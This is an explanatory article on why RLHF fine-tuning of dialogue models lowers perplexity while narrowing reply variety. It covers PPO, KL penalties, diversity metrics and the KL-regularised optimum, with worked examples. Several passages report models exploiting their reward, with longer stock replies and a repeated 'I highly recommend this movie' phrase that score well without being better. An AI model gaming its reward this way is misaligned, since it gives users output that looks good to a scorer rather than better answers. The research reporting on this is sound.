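# Reinforcement learning fine-tuning of dialogue models: why perplexity can fall while replies become less varied

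## How dialogue models are trained with rewards, and how variety is measured

Developers of conversational language models usually finish training with reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a scoring function grades them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Text from the finished model often has lower perplexity, which means a language model can predict it more easily and is a standard sign of fluency, but the model's replies to any one question grow more alike. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) reports both effects in the same runs. When the researchers optimized a 7-billion-parameter dialogue model too strongly for reward, perplexity fell, and the replies grew longer and settled into fixed patterns that scored well but that human judges did not rate as better.

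### Replies as a probability distribution

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities along it:

p(reply | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

A dialogue model defines a probability distribution over all possible replies to a question, and each run draws one of them. The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a three-token reply whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18. The probabilities of all replies add up to one, so training that makes one reply more likely must make others less likely. Variety is a property of the whole distribution, and a single reply is poor evidence of it.

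### The stages of training

Training starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, so its output distribution is broad. Given a question, the model may answer it, continue with more questions, or produce something that resembles a forum thread.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic way to turn a base model into an assistant, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example replies, from people or from other models, and train the model to give each token in them a higher probability. This is still imitation, but on a narrower and better-chosen set of texts. SFT is hard to leave out of this method. When Zheng and colleagues tried running reinforcement learning without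 it, the model's command of language broke down.

Next come human comparisons. People read two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The reward model is typically a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Its training minimises

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the chosen reply scores 2 and the rejected one 1, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round the loss is 1.31. Only the difference enters the formula, so a score of 2 does not mean "good" in any absolute sense; it means better than another reply to the same prompt that scored 1.

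In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, using about 120,000 posts and their summaries for SFT and about 64,000 comparisons for the reward model.

The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) proper, which trains the model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The traditional algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

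### One PPO update

Training uses four networks: the model being trained, the reward model, a frozen reference model (normally the SFT model), and a value model, which estimates how much reward is still to come given an unfinished reply.

The update begins with the model in training sampling replies to a batch of prompts (128 in Zheng and colleagues' experiments). The program records the probability the model gave to each sampled token, and the reward model then scores every finished reply.

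From that score the program subtracts the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

total reward = r(prompt, reply) − β × KL(model in training, reference model)

In practice, the program applies the penalty to each token, as Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) describe in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*. The penalty is β times the difference between the token's log-probability under the model in training and under the reference model. If a token has probability 0.6 under the model in training and 0.2 under the reference model, the difference is about 1.10, and at β = 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.055. A token that has become less likely than under the reference model has a negative penalty, which slightly raises the reward, but the average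 penalty over the model's own replies is never negative. Zheng and colleagues found the penalty critical for stable training at β = 0.05, but they report that Anthropic had set β to 0.001 and seen little effect.

Now the program has to decide which tokens deserve credit, and for this it compares what happened with what the value model expected. For the token at position t,

δ(t) = reward at t + γ × V(after the token) − V(before the token)

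where V is the value model's estimate and γ is a discount on later reward. The advantage of the token adds up these surprises from that point on, with shrinking weights:

A(t) = δ(t) + γλ δ(t+1) + (γλ)² δ(t+2) + …

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the advantage is calculated from only one step ahead, so it depends heavily on the value model being right. At 1, it is calculated from all the rewards that actually followed, which removes that dependence but adds a lot of noise. At any setting, training depends on how a reply's reward compares with the value model's prediction. If the model predicts 1.0 for a prompt, a reply that receives 1.8 becomes more likely, and one that receives 0.7 becomes less likely, even if a reader would have been happy with it.

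The update itself pushes up tokens with positive advantage and pushes down the others, within limits. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability at the time of sampling. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where the clip function holds ρ inside the stated range. With ε = 0.2, a token that had probability 0.30 and a positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability passes 0.36. With a negative advantage, there is nothing more to gain once it drops below 0.24. The program also corrects the value model, by shrinking the squared error of its estimates, and then samples a fresh batch.

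Clipping and the KL penalty both discourage large changes to the model, but they measure change from different starting points. Clipping compares the model with itself at the start of the current round, so it limits the change within each round but not the total over many rounds. The KL penalty penalizes that total change because it compares the model with a fixed reference model.

The reward model scores one reply at a time, so sixteen different good replies earn no more than the same good reply repeated sixteen times. In the standard recipe, the KL penalty is the only term in the reward that depends on the spread of the model's distribution over replies. Some implementations add an explicit bonus for entropy, a measure of that spread. Zheng and colleagues found that the bonus was very sensitive to its settings and no clear improvement on the KL penalty.

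Much recent evidence comes from two variants. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones, with the reference model as baseline. Training on verifiable rewards is still reinforcement learning, but the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct or a program passes its tests. Developers also combine the two. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, study the openly released Olmo 3 models, whose main versions are trained with SFT, then DPO, then verifiable rewards with no KL penalty. Another Olmo 3 line trains the base model directly on verifiable rewards, skipping the SFT stage that Zheng and colleagues needed.

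### Entropy and sampling temperature

Entropy puts a number on how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all the options. The exponential of the entropy, exp(H), is easier to interpret because it gives an effective number of options. If four next tokens are equally likely, exp(H) is 4. If one has probability 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, exp(H) is about 1.2, so there is hardly more than one option in practice.

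Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, define the branching factor as the exponential of the average entropy per token in a reply. They estimated it for base and fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, from 50 sampled replies at a time. Fine-tuning cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and sometimes by a factor of ten at the first few tokens of a reply, from about 12 to 1.2. The fine-tuned models had been through both instruction tuning and preference training, so these figures don't show how much each contributed to the drop.

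A model can have a low branching factor and still give dissimilar replies. For example, a model might pick one of sixteen memorised replies at its first token, with equal probability, and then recite the remaining 99 tokens with certainty. Its branching factor would be about 1.03, yet the sixteen replies could have nothing in common. O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) separate the diversity of token-level predictions from the diversity of whole outputs in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, and found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

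Temperature (T) is a setting that the user chooses for sampling. It raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 sharpens them to 0.94 and 0.06, and 2 flattens them to 0.67 and 0.33. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens before drawing and keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p.

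Differences in these settings make results from different papers hard to compare. Kirk and colleagues sampled at temperature 1. Karouzos and colleagues used temperature 0.6 with p = 0.95 for every model, although the developers of the Olmo 3 base model recommend a temperature of 1.0. Comparisons within each study are fair in the sense that all models had the same settings, but the absolute numbers are not comparable between the two studies.

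### Measures that count words

Entropy requires access to the model's probabilities. Most studies instead draw a set of replies and measure how much they differ.

The oldest measures count n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. Distinct-n divides the number of different n-grams in the set of replies by the total number. Self-BLEU scores each reply against the others with BLEU, a measure of word overlap from machine translation, so a high value means the replies are alike. Length distorts distinct-n because longer texts repeat more, so Kirk et al. and Karouzos et al. both use a corrected version, which divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected if the same total were drawn at random from the vocabulary.

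Variety in wording does not always match variety in meaning. Here are two invented sets of replies to someone who asks whether to take an umbrella.

- Set A: "Yes, take an umbrella." "Definitely pack your brolly." "I would bring one."
- Set B: "You should take an umbrella." "You should not take an umbrella." "You should take an umbrella only if you are walking."

Set A contains one piece of advice worded three ways. Its twelve words are all different, so its distinct-1 is 1.0, the highest possible value. Set B contains three different pieces of advice, two of which contradict each other, but it has only ten different words out of 21, so its distinct-1 is 0.48.

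Measures of wording and meaning can also move in opposite directions in real models. Karouzos and colleagues compared stories written by the Olmo 3 base model and the final reasoning version. The corrected n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, which alone would suggest that training had made the stories more varied, but diversity of meaning, measured with sentence embeddings, fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

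### Measures that compare meanings

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual embedding-based measure of variety is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of replies. It is near 0 when the replies mean much the same thing and near 1 when they are mostly unrelated.

An average over pairs hides how the replies group together. If sixteen replies form two groups of eight, identical within each group (distance 0) and unrelated across groups (distance 1), their mean pairwise distance is 0.53. Sixteen replies that all differ from one another by exactly 0.53 have the same mean, even though the first set contains only two ideas and the second contains something closer to sixteen versions of one idea.

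The Vendi score distinguishes these cases. It arranges the similarities between K replies in a K-by-K table, divides the table by K, and computes the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues (numbers that describe how many independent directions the replies spread along). The result is an effective number of different replies, ranging from 1 when all are identical to K when no two are at all similar. The two-camp set scores 2 and the evenly spread set about 7.7. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022), which introduced the measure, shows that it doubles when the number of separate groups in a sample doubles, which is roughly what most people mean by "twice as varied".

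Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They split diversity into variety (how many categories a collection contains), balance (how evenly the items fall into them) and disparity (how far apart the categories are). They then built series of datasets in which only one of the three changed, and checked whether each measure ranked the datasets correctly. On Wikipedia sentences, the rank correlation between the Vendi score and the true order averaged 0.77, and the best measure, Graph Entropy, which treats the texts as a network, reached 0.88. Mean pairwise distance did well on simulated data, but its score fell by roughly half on real text, and they advise against using it at all.

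This is a problem because mean pairwise distance is the main measure of variety in meaning in both Kirk and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues. It probably does not overturn their findings. The test used collections of 10,000 single sentences, which are very different from sixteen replies to one question. The weakness also depended partly on the embedding model, and with a different one, mean pairwise distance gave reasonable results on variety and balance. Karouzos and colleagues also report Vendi scores, but any fault in the embeddings affects those too. If the embeddings place "take an umbrella" and "do not take an umbrella" close together because they share nearly every word, the Vendi score will count them as almost one reply.

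Contradiction-based measures address that case using natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, Stasaski and Hearst (2022) run an NLI classifier on every ordered pair of replies and add 1 for a contradiction, 0 for a neutral pair and −1 for an entailment. A refined version weights each label by the classifier's confidence. If the classifier labels every pair in set A as an entailment, the set scores −6, while the contradiction between the first two replies in set B adds 2 to that set's score, 1 for each order.

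Stasaski and Hearst checked the measures against two collections of dialogue replies that Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant had released. In one, a model generated the replies, and its temperature set the amount of variety. In the other, people wrote sets of replies that had either similar or different meanings, and they varied the wording in both cases. The figures are rank correlations between each measure and the intended level of variety.

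| Measure | Variety set by temperature | Variety of meaning, written by people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human judges | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Distinct-n | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Sentence-embedding distance | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| NLI, weighted by confidence | 0.44 | 0.62 |

Distinct-n tracks sampling temperature better than people's judgments do, but it is a poor guide to variety in meaning. The NLI measure tracks temperature less well than people's judgments do, but it is a better guide to variety in meaning. Its lead over embedding distance in the last column is within the margin of error.

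NLI-based diversity scores can be misleading too. Two short stories about different people seldom contradict each other, so they count as neutral however different they are. But a model that gives a right and a wrong answer to the same sum gets a higher diversity score because the answers contradict each other. The classifiers were also trained on single sentences, so researchers have to split longer replies. Kirk and colleagues compare sampled sentences, while Karouzos and colleagues match sentences by their position in the reply. None of the measures described here, whether of words or of meanings, checks the quality of the replies, so random strings of words would score very well on distinct-n.

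### Within one prompt and across prompts

Any of these measures can answer two different questions, depending on which replies go into the set. Within-prompt diversity is about several replies to the same prompt. Across-prompt diversity is about replies to different prompts. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 replies to each of 500 prompts and computed, for a measure D,

within-prompt diversity = average over the 500 prompts of D(the 16 replies to that prompt)

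across-prompt diversity = D(the first reply to each of the 500 prompts)

Within-prompt and across-prompt diversity can change independently. A model that always gives the same correct capital city for each country has no within-prompt diversity but high across-prompt diversity. A model that opens every reply with the same compliment and closes with the same offer of further help loses across-prompt diversity, even if the middle varies. The old complaint that chatbots answer everything with "I don't know" was about low across-prompt diversity. Stasaski and Hearst point out that dialogue researchers traditionally measured diversity across prompts, with one reply per conversation.

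In the summarisation experiments of Kirk and colleagues, RLHF sharply reduced within-prompt diversity compared with SFT, as measured by both n-gram counts and embedding distance. Diversity across prompts fell much less. The NLI measure showed no meaningful difference within or across prompts. This suggests that the summaries became more alike in wording and topic, but not noticeably more consistent in what they asserted. In initial tests on general instruction-following models, the team found no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspected that this was due to the measures, which work best on outputs of about a sentence, and noted that RLHF models tend to write longer replies, which can confound the comparison. Their clearest result is therefore for short summaries, which are shorter than most chat replies.

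## Why perplexity can fall while replies become less varied

Perplexity is a score that a model gives to text. When researchers report that a dialogue model's perplexity fell after reward training, they may mean the model's score on its own replies, another model's score on those replies, or the model's score on text written by people. Reward training can lower one of these scores while raising another, so a reported drop is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which model did the scoring and where the text came from.

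### Self-perplexity, outside perplexity and perplexity on human text

For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

PyTorch's *torcheval.metrics.Perplexity*, a standard tool for evaluating models, uses this formula. A model that gives every token in a text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4 on that text, the same as if it picked each token at random from four equally likely options. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which occurs when the model gives every token in the text a probability of 1.

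To keep the next formulas short, suppose each reply is a single token y. Let π be the dialogue model, m a second, fixed model, and h the distribution of replies people would write.

self-perplexity = exp(−Σ π(y) × log π(y))

outside perplexity = exp(−Σ π(y) × log m(y))

perplexity on human text = exp(−Σ h(y) × log π(y))

In each formula, the first probability shows where the text comes from and the one inside the logarithm shows which model scores it.

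Self-perplexity is the exponential of the model's own entropy, so it depends only on the model and measures how concentrated its distribution is. Outside perplexity is low when the replies resemble what the fixed model would write, so researchers often use it as a rough measure of fluency. Perplexity on human text measures how well the model predicts what people write. It rises sharply when people sometimes write a reply that the model would almost never produce, because that reply adds a large term to the sum.

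The same model can get different perplexities on the same text, depending on how the text is fed in. A long document has to be split into windows, and tokens near the start of a window are harder to predict because they have little context before them. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives an example where perplexity is 19.44 with windows that do not overlap and 16.44 with windows that overlap by half. A difference of a few points between papers may therefore come only from the choice of windows.

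### An example with four replies

Suppose a prompt has four possible replies, each one token long. Before reward training, the model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The reward is highest for the first reply, slightly lower for the second and lower still for the other two. After training, the probabilities are about 0.78, 0.216, 0.003 and 0.00001. Suppose also that people write the four replies in the same proportions as the original model, and that the original model is the fixed outside scorer.

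| Measure | Source of the text | Scoring model | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-perplexity | Model in training | Model in training | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Outside perplexity | Model in training | Old model | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Perplexity on human text | People | Model in training | 3.6 | about 18 |

Self-perplexity falls because the model now has fewer than two effective options. Outside perplexity falls because the new output consists almost entirely of the two replies to which the old model gave the highest probabilities. On human text, the average negative log-probability rises from 1.28 to about 2.9, which raises perplexity to about 18. Around four fifths of the 2.9 comes from the last two replies, which people write only 30% of the time.

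All three "after" figures describe the same trained model. A researcher could cite either of the first two as evidence that the text had become more fluent, or the third as evidence that the model had become five times worse at predicting what people say.

Outside perplexity also splits neatly into two parts:

outside perplexity = self-perplexity × exp(KL(model in training, scoring model))

In the example, the KL divergence is 0.44 and its exponential is 1.55. Multiplying this by the self-perplexity of 1.71 gives an outside perplexity of 2.7. Narrowing lowers the self-perplexity, while moving away from the scoring model raises the KL divergence. Outside perplexity falls if the narrowing has the larger effect and rises if the move away does.

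Perplexity can also fall without any training. If the old model samples at a temperature of 0.5 and an unmodified copy scores the output, perplexity drops from 3.6 to 3.1 only because the sampler picks the most likely replies more often.

### The collapse in PPO training

Zheng and colleagues observed a fall in self-perplexity, which they describe as the model's uncertainty about its current response. They started with a 7-billion-parameter SFT model, built on a Chinese adaptation of Meta's LLaMA and fine-tuned on a million instruction examples. They then ran PPO on 28,000 queries, 20,000 for helpfulness and 8,000 for harmlessness.

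In the runs with plain ("vanilla") PPO, reward rose and the training losses converged, but behaviour did not improve according to either people or OpenAI's GPT-4, which served as an automatic judge. The distribution of rewards on held-out prompts kept its shape while training was stable and grew a long tail after the collapse. Over the same period, the replies became longer, self-perplexity fell, and the KL divergence from the SFT model changed sharply. The team recommends watching these quantities during training, because the reward and loss curves did not show the collapse.

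Early in training, reply length and self-perplexity changed in much the same way under every method Zheng and colleagues tried, including the stable ones, so a fall in self-perplexity was not enough to identify a bad run. They suspect that a bias in the reward model caused these early changes. The methods differed later in training. Normalising the rewards and clipping them to a narrow range kept training steady for a while, but the metrics continued to drift, which suggested that longer training would still lead to collapse. The KL penalty gave lasting stability, and replies improved while the model stayed very close to the SFT model. Human judges preferred the English model trained with the final recipe, which includes the KL penalty, on 44% of helpfulness prompts and the SFT model on 30%.

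This is good evidence that reward can rise and self-perplexity can fall without any gain in quality. It is weaker evidence that replies became less varied. Perplexity, length and KL divergence do not measure differences between replies to the same prompt, so the claim that the model fell into fixed patterns rests mainly on the researchers' description of its output.

### A task where perplexity rose

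A sentiment experiment by Ramamurthy and colleagues seems to show the opposite. They gave GPT-2 (117 million parameters) the opening of a movie review and trained it to write the next 48 tokens as positively as possible, using a sentiment classifier to supply the reward. In the runs with a KL penalty, the program adjusted the penalty's weight, β, during training to keep the divergence near a target. Other runs had no penalty.

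| | Untrained GPT-2 | PPO with KL penalty | PPO without KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment score | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Perplexity | 32.2 | 33.8 | 41.9 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Coherence, rated by people | 3.60 | 3.46 | 3.16 |

Without the penalty, the model learned to produce phrases such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the review was about. Variety across prompts, measured by distinct-2, fell by about a third, while perplexity rose. Raters found the text more positive but less coherent.

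The paper lists this measure as "Perplexity (GPT-2)", which is ambiguous because GPT-2 was also the model being trained. It could be outside perplexity, with a fixed copy of GPT-2 scoring the completions, or perplexity on human text, with the trained GPT-2 scoring real reviews. It is unlikely to be self-perplexity, because a model that repeats stock phrases should have lower perplexity on its own output.

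The rise makes sense whether the perplexity was measured on human text or was outside perplexity. In the four-reply example, the narrower model had a much higher perplexity on human text. Outside perplexity can also rise if the reward instead favours the fourth reply, which had a probability of only 0.1 under the old model. If training raises that probability to 0.97 and leaves the other replies at 0.01 each, self-perplexity falls from 3.6 to 1.2, but outside perplexity rises from 3.6 to 9.7. Self-perplexity falls because the new model gives one reply nearly all the probability, and outside perplexity rises because that reply was unlikely under the old model. Removing the KL penalty makes this outcome more likely, since nothing in the reward then discourages drift from the old model. The two results are compatible because Zheng and colleagues saw self-perplexity fall, while Ramamurthy and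 colleagues saw a different quantity rise.

Another run in the sentiment study suggests that perplexity is not a reliable measure of variety. When the researchers kept the KL penalty but removed the discount on later reward, perplexity rose to 41.0, while Distinct-2, the share of distinct word pairs, stayed at 0.295, the same as for untrained GPT-2. The model trained without the penalty had only slightly higher perplexity, but its Distinct-2 was a third lower.

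### How many ways a reply can continue

The branching factor, the measure that Yang and colleagues use to compare base and fine-tuned models, is closely related to self-perplexity. Its formula is

branching factor = exp((1/N) × H(reply | prompt))

where H is the entropy of the distribution over whole replies and N is their length in tokens. The exponential of H is the effective number of different replies. A tree that splits into B branches at each of N steps has B^N endpoints, so setting B^N equal to exp(H) and solving for B gives the formula.

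Small changes per token compound over the length of a reply. If the branching factor halves, the effective number of different 20-token replies falls by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. The two- to fivefold drop in branching factor that Yang and colleagues found after fine-tuning therefore implies a very large drop in the effective number of different replies.

Calculating the entropy exactly means summing over all candidate tokens at every step, which takes a lot of computation for long replies. For these, the researchers use the average negative log-probability of the tokens the model sampled, supported by a theorem showing that the two quantities converge as replies get longer. The exponential of that average is self-perplexity, so for long replies entropy and self-perplexity measure nearly the same thing.

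The study also found a cause of low self-perplexity that is unrelated to reward training. In both base and fine-tuned models, the branching factor tends to fall as a reply goes on, even when the prompt is a string of random tokens. When the researchers replaced the start of a reply with random tokens and let the model continue, the branching factor jumped and then began to fall again in both kinds of model. They explain the decline by saying that a model becomes more certain as it conditions on more of its own text. Fine-tuning lowers the branching factor throughout the reply and makes its early decline steeper.

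Reply length alone could explain part of the fall in average self-perplexity that Zheng and colleagues found, because their collapsed models wrote longer replies and later tokens are usually easier to predict. Their perplexity curves don't control for this, which would require comparing replies cut to the same length. Yang and colleagues did control for length when they compared models trained to write out long chains of reasoning with ordinary instruction-tuned models. The reasoning models had lower branching factors at every length, including at the very start.

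#### Steering a base model with a few words

Yang and colleagues suspect that a base model already contains many low-entropy paths, and that fine-tuning steers it onto them through typical assistant words such as "Sure" rather than building the narrow distribution from scratch.

One experiment tested this without training any model. The 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3 wrote most of each reply. Whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters supplied one word, and then the base model continued. Most of these words came early in the reply. The base model's branching factor fell quickly on a set of general instructions and more slowly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

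The experiment's design made some fall in branching factor likely, because the small model supplied words where the base model's distribution was broad. But it supplied only occasional words. The base model wrote nearly everything after the opening, and its branching factor there was lower than when it wrote alone. This fits the idea that narrow paths exist before fine-tuning. It does not show that fine-tuned models reach them in the same way, or that reward training in particular is responsible, because the small model had been through both SFT and preference training.

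### Human text becomes harder to predict

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) measured both self-perplexity and perplexity on human text for the base and RLHF versions of Llama 2 and OLMo, an openly released model family.

Self-perplexity, a model's perplexity on text it generated, was lower after RLHF. When continuing their own text, the RLHF models assigned the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9. The base models averaged well below 0.7 on both their own text and human text.

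Perplexity on human text rose instead. The researchers tested the models on nine collections, including web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers, recent BBC news, and conversations with chat assistants, and the RLHF models were consistently worse at predicting them than the base models they came from. This is unsurprising for web pages, since dialogue fine-tuning doesn't train models to imitate them. It is more surprising for the assistant conversations, which are much closer to what these models learn to write.

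Two further tests suggest that the loss of predictive ability is fairly deep. In the first, the researchers gave each base model and its RLHF version extra training on text from the same collections. The RLHF versions still did worse, so a little extra training did not restore the ability. In the second, they checked whether RLHF had distorted the probabilities but kept the tokens in the right order. They counted how many wrong tokens each model ranked above the true next token in a set of narrative passages, and the RLHF model did worse here too. Raising the sampling temperature would not fix this, because temperature changes the probabilities of tokens but not their order.

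The four-reply example predicts the direction of these results, but its replies are one token long, so it cannot show how a model behaves after someone else has written the beginning. Li and colleagues counted how many tokens had a probability above one in a hundred million at each step. RLHF models had far fewer such tokens than base models when continuing their own text, but slightly more on human text. The narrowing therefore appears mainly when a model continues its own text. On human text, its distribution is at least as broad as a base model's, but it predicts the text less accurately.

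#### Shared phrases in different replies

Li and colleagues also sampled 100 replies to each of 80 prompts to see what the predictable text contained. They set top-p to 0.7 for the base model and 0.9 for the RLHF model so that the two had similar n-gram diversity. The RLHF replies still had far more long passages in common. On average, the most common 10-gram for a prompt appeared in 60 of the 100 RLHF replies, almost twice as many as for the base model. About a quarter of the RLHF replies shared a 25-gram, which is roughly a sentence.

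When asked about the differences between Python and JavaScript, Llama 2's chat version repeated the same long phrases in the same order in nearly every reply, with freer wording in between. These recurring phrases are called anchor spans. Overall n-gram counts can fail to show this repetition because the varied wording between the anchor spans offsets it.

The researchers argue that the repeated spans work as an outline, because a model must be able to predict its own later text to write a long, coherent reply, and familiar passages make that easier. They conclude that there may be an unavoidable trade-off between acting towards a goal and predicting arbitrary text. As evidence, they trained a linear classifier to predict upcoming tokens from a model's internal activations, and it did better on RLHF models writing their own text. But as the researchers partly acknowledge, more predictable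 text is easier to predict ahead whether or not the model plans. The repetition is well documented, but the planning explanation remains a hypothesis. Comparing base models with finished RLHF models also cannot separate the effect of reward training from that of the SFT before it.

### Predictable text and good text

Perplexity depends only on probabilities, so a model that always gives the right answer to a sum and one that always gives the same wrong answer can both have a self-perplexity of 1. Yang and colleagues point out that a low branching factor can be desirable when a question has one correct answer, because the probability may be concentrated on that answer. In their results on the science and engineering questions in MMLU, branching factor and correctness are only loosely connected across models.

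| Model | Branching factor | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 1.31 | 78.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned | 1.28 | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 1.31 | 63.0% |
| Llama 8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 1.23 | 66.3% |

All four models used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, a standard setting for such tests, and their outputs were about equally predictable. Accuracy mostly followed model size. The large base model and the small fine-tuned model had the same branching factor, but their accuracy differed by 15 points.

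Concentration made the models more reliable under looser sampling. When the researchers raised the temperature to 1 and stopped discarding unlikely tokens, the large base model's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 63.5%. The fine-tuned version's accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%, because it already gave poor tokens less probability. This is an improvement for a user who wants one dependable answer, and self-perplexity may also fall.

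In open-ended writing, the most predictable text is often not what readers like best. Raters in the movie-review study gave human continuations an average coherence score of 4.13, while no version of GPT-2 scored above 3.60. Li and colleagues' RLHF models also predicted human writing less well than their own output.

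## The case that the training objective itself asks for narrow output

In the four-reply example, reward training moved the probabilities from 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to about 0.78, 0.216, 0.003 and 0.00001. These numbers are the exact optimum of the standard RLHF objective for one choice of rewards and β. A perfect algorithm with a perfect reward would produce them, so they need not result from a reward model that undervalued the last two replies or an algorithm that stopped exploring too early. If this view is right, narrow output is a correct solution to the problem that developers set, and better data or optimisation would not remove it.

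### The optimum without a KL penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from the plain objective, which is the average reward of the model's replies:

J = Σ π(y) × r(y)

An average can never exceed the largest value in it, so J is highest when all the probability is on the highest-scoring reply. Suppose the rewards in the four-reply example are 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0. The original model earns 0.77 on average, and a model that always gives the first reply earns 1.0. The second reply is nearly as good, but giving it instead of the first lowers the reward by 0.1. If several replies tie for the highest score, every way of dividing the probability among them gives the same J, including putting it all on one.

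Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from poor exploration and faulty rewards. The optimum would be the same even if training sampled evenly from all possible texts, or if the reward captured human preferences exactly and the first reply really was the best.

They concede that in translation or summarisation there is a case for caring only about the single best output, but they give two reasons to want the whole distribution. It lets people measure how uncertain the model is, and the single most likely output is often poor, so methods that take the whole distribution into account can do much better.

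### The optimum with a KL penalty

The standard recipe subtracts a KL penalty. If ref(y) is the reference model's probability for a reply, the objective becomes

J = Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β × log(π(y) / ref(y))]

The optimum follows in a few lines. The reward r(y) equals β × log(exp(r(y)/β)), so it can go inside the logarithm:

J = −β × Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / (ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)))

The products ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Call their total Z and divide by it:

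opt(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of this new distribution, the objective is

J = β × log Z − β × KL(π, opt)

The first term does not depend on the model being trained. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π equals opt.

With β = 0.1, the formula gives the "after" column of the four-reply example.

| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | Probability at the optimum |
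| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.4 | 1.0 | 22,026 | 8,811 | 0.782 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.9 | 8,103 | 2,431 | 0.216 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.5 | 148 | 30 | 0.003 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and the optimum as the posterior. They argue that this explains why RLHF keeps the fluency and diversity of the original model. The penalty does protect some variety in this example. A model that always gave the first reply would get a reward of 1.0 minus a penalty of 0.09, for a total of 0.91, while the optimum scores 0.93.

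How much variety survives depends on β, as the effective number of replies in the last column shows.

| β | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Effective number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.003 | 0.00001 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.99997 | 0.00003 | about 10^−22 | about 10^−44 | 1.0 |

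The formula depends only on the ratio of reward to β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A published value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

### Small reward gaps and equal rewards

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the same formula to argue nearly the opposite of Korbak and colleagues. They compare two replies, a and b, so that Z cancels:

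opt(a) / opt(b) = ref(a) / ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

With β at 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 between two replies multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by exp(100), or more than 10^43. GX-Chen and colleagues describe this β as commonly used, and Zheng and colleagues attribute it to Anthropic. For a reward model trained on human comparisons, a gap of 0.1 means that about 52.5% of people would prefer the higher-scoring reply. The optimal policy would therefore almost always choose that reply over the other, even though most readers would hardly notice the difference. With the β of 0.05 that Kirk and colleagues used, the same gap multiplies the odds by exp(2), or about 7.

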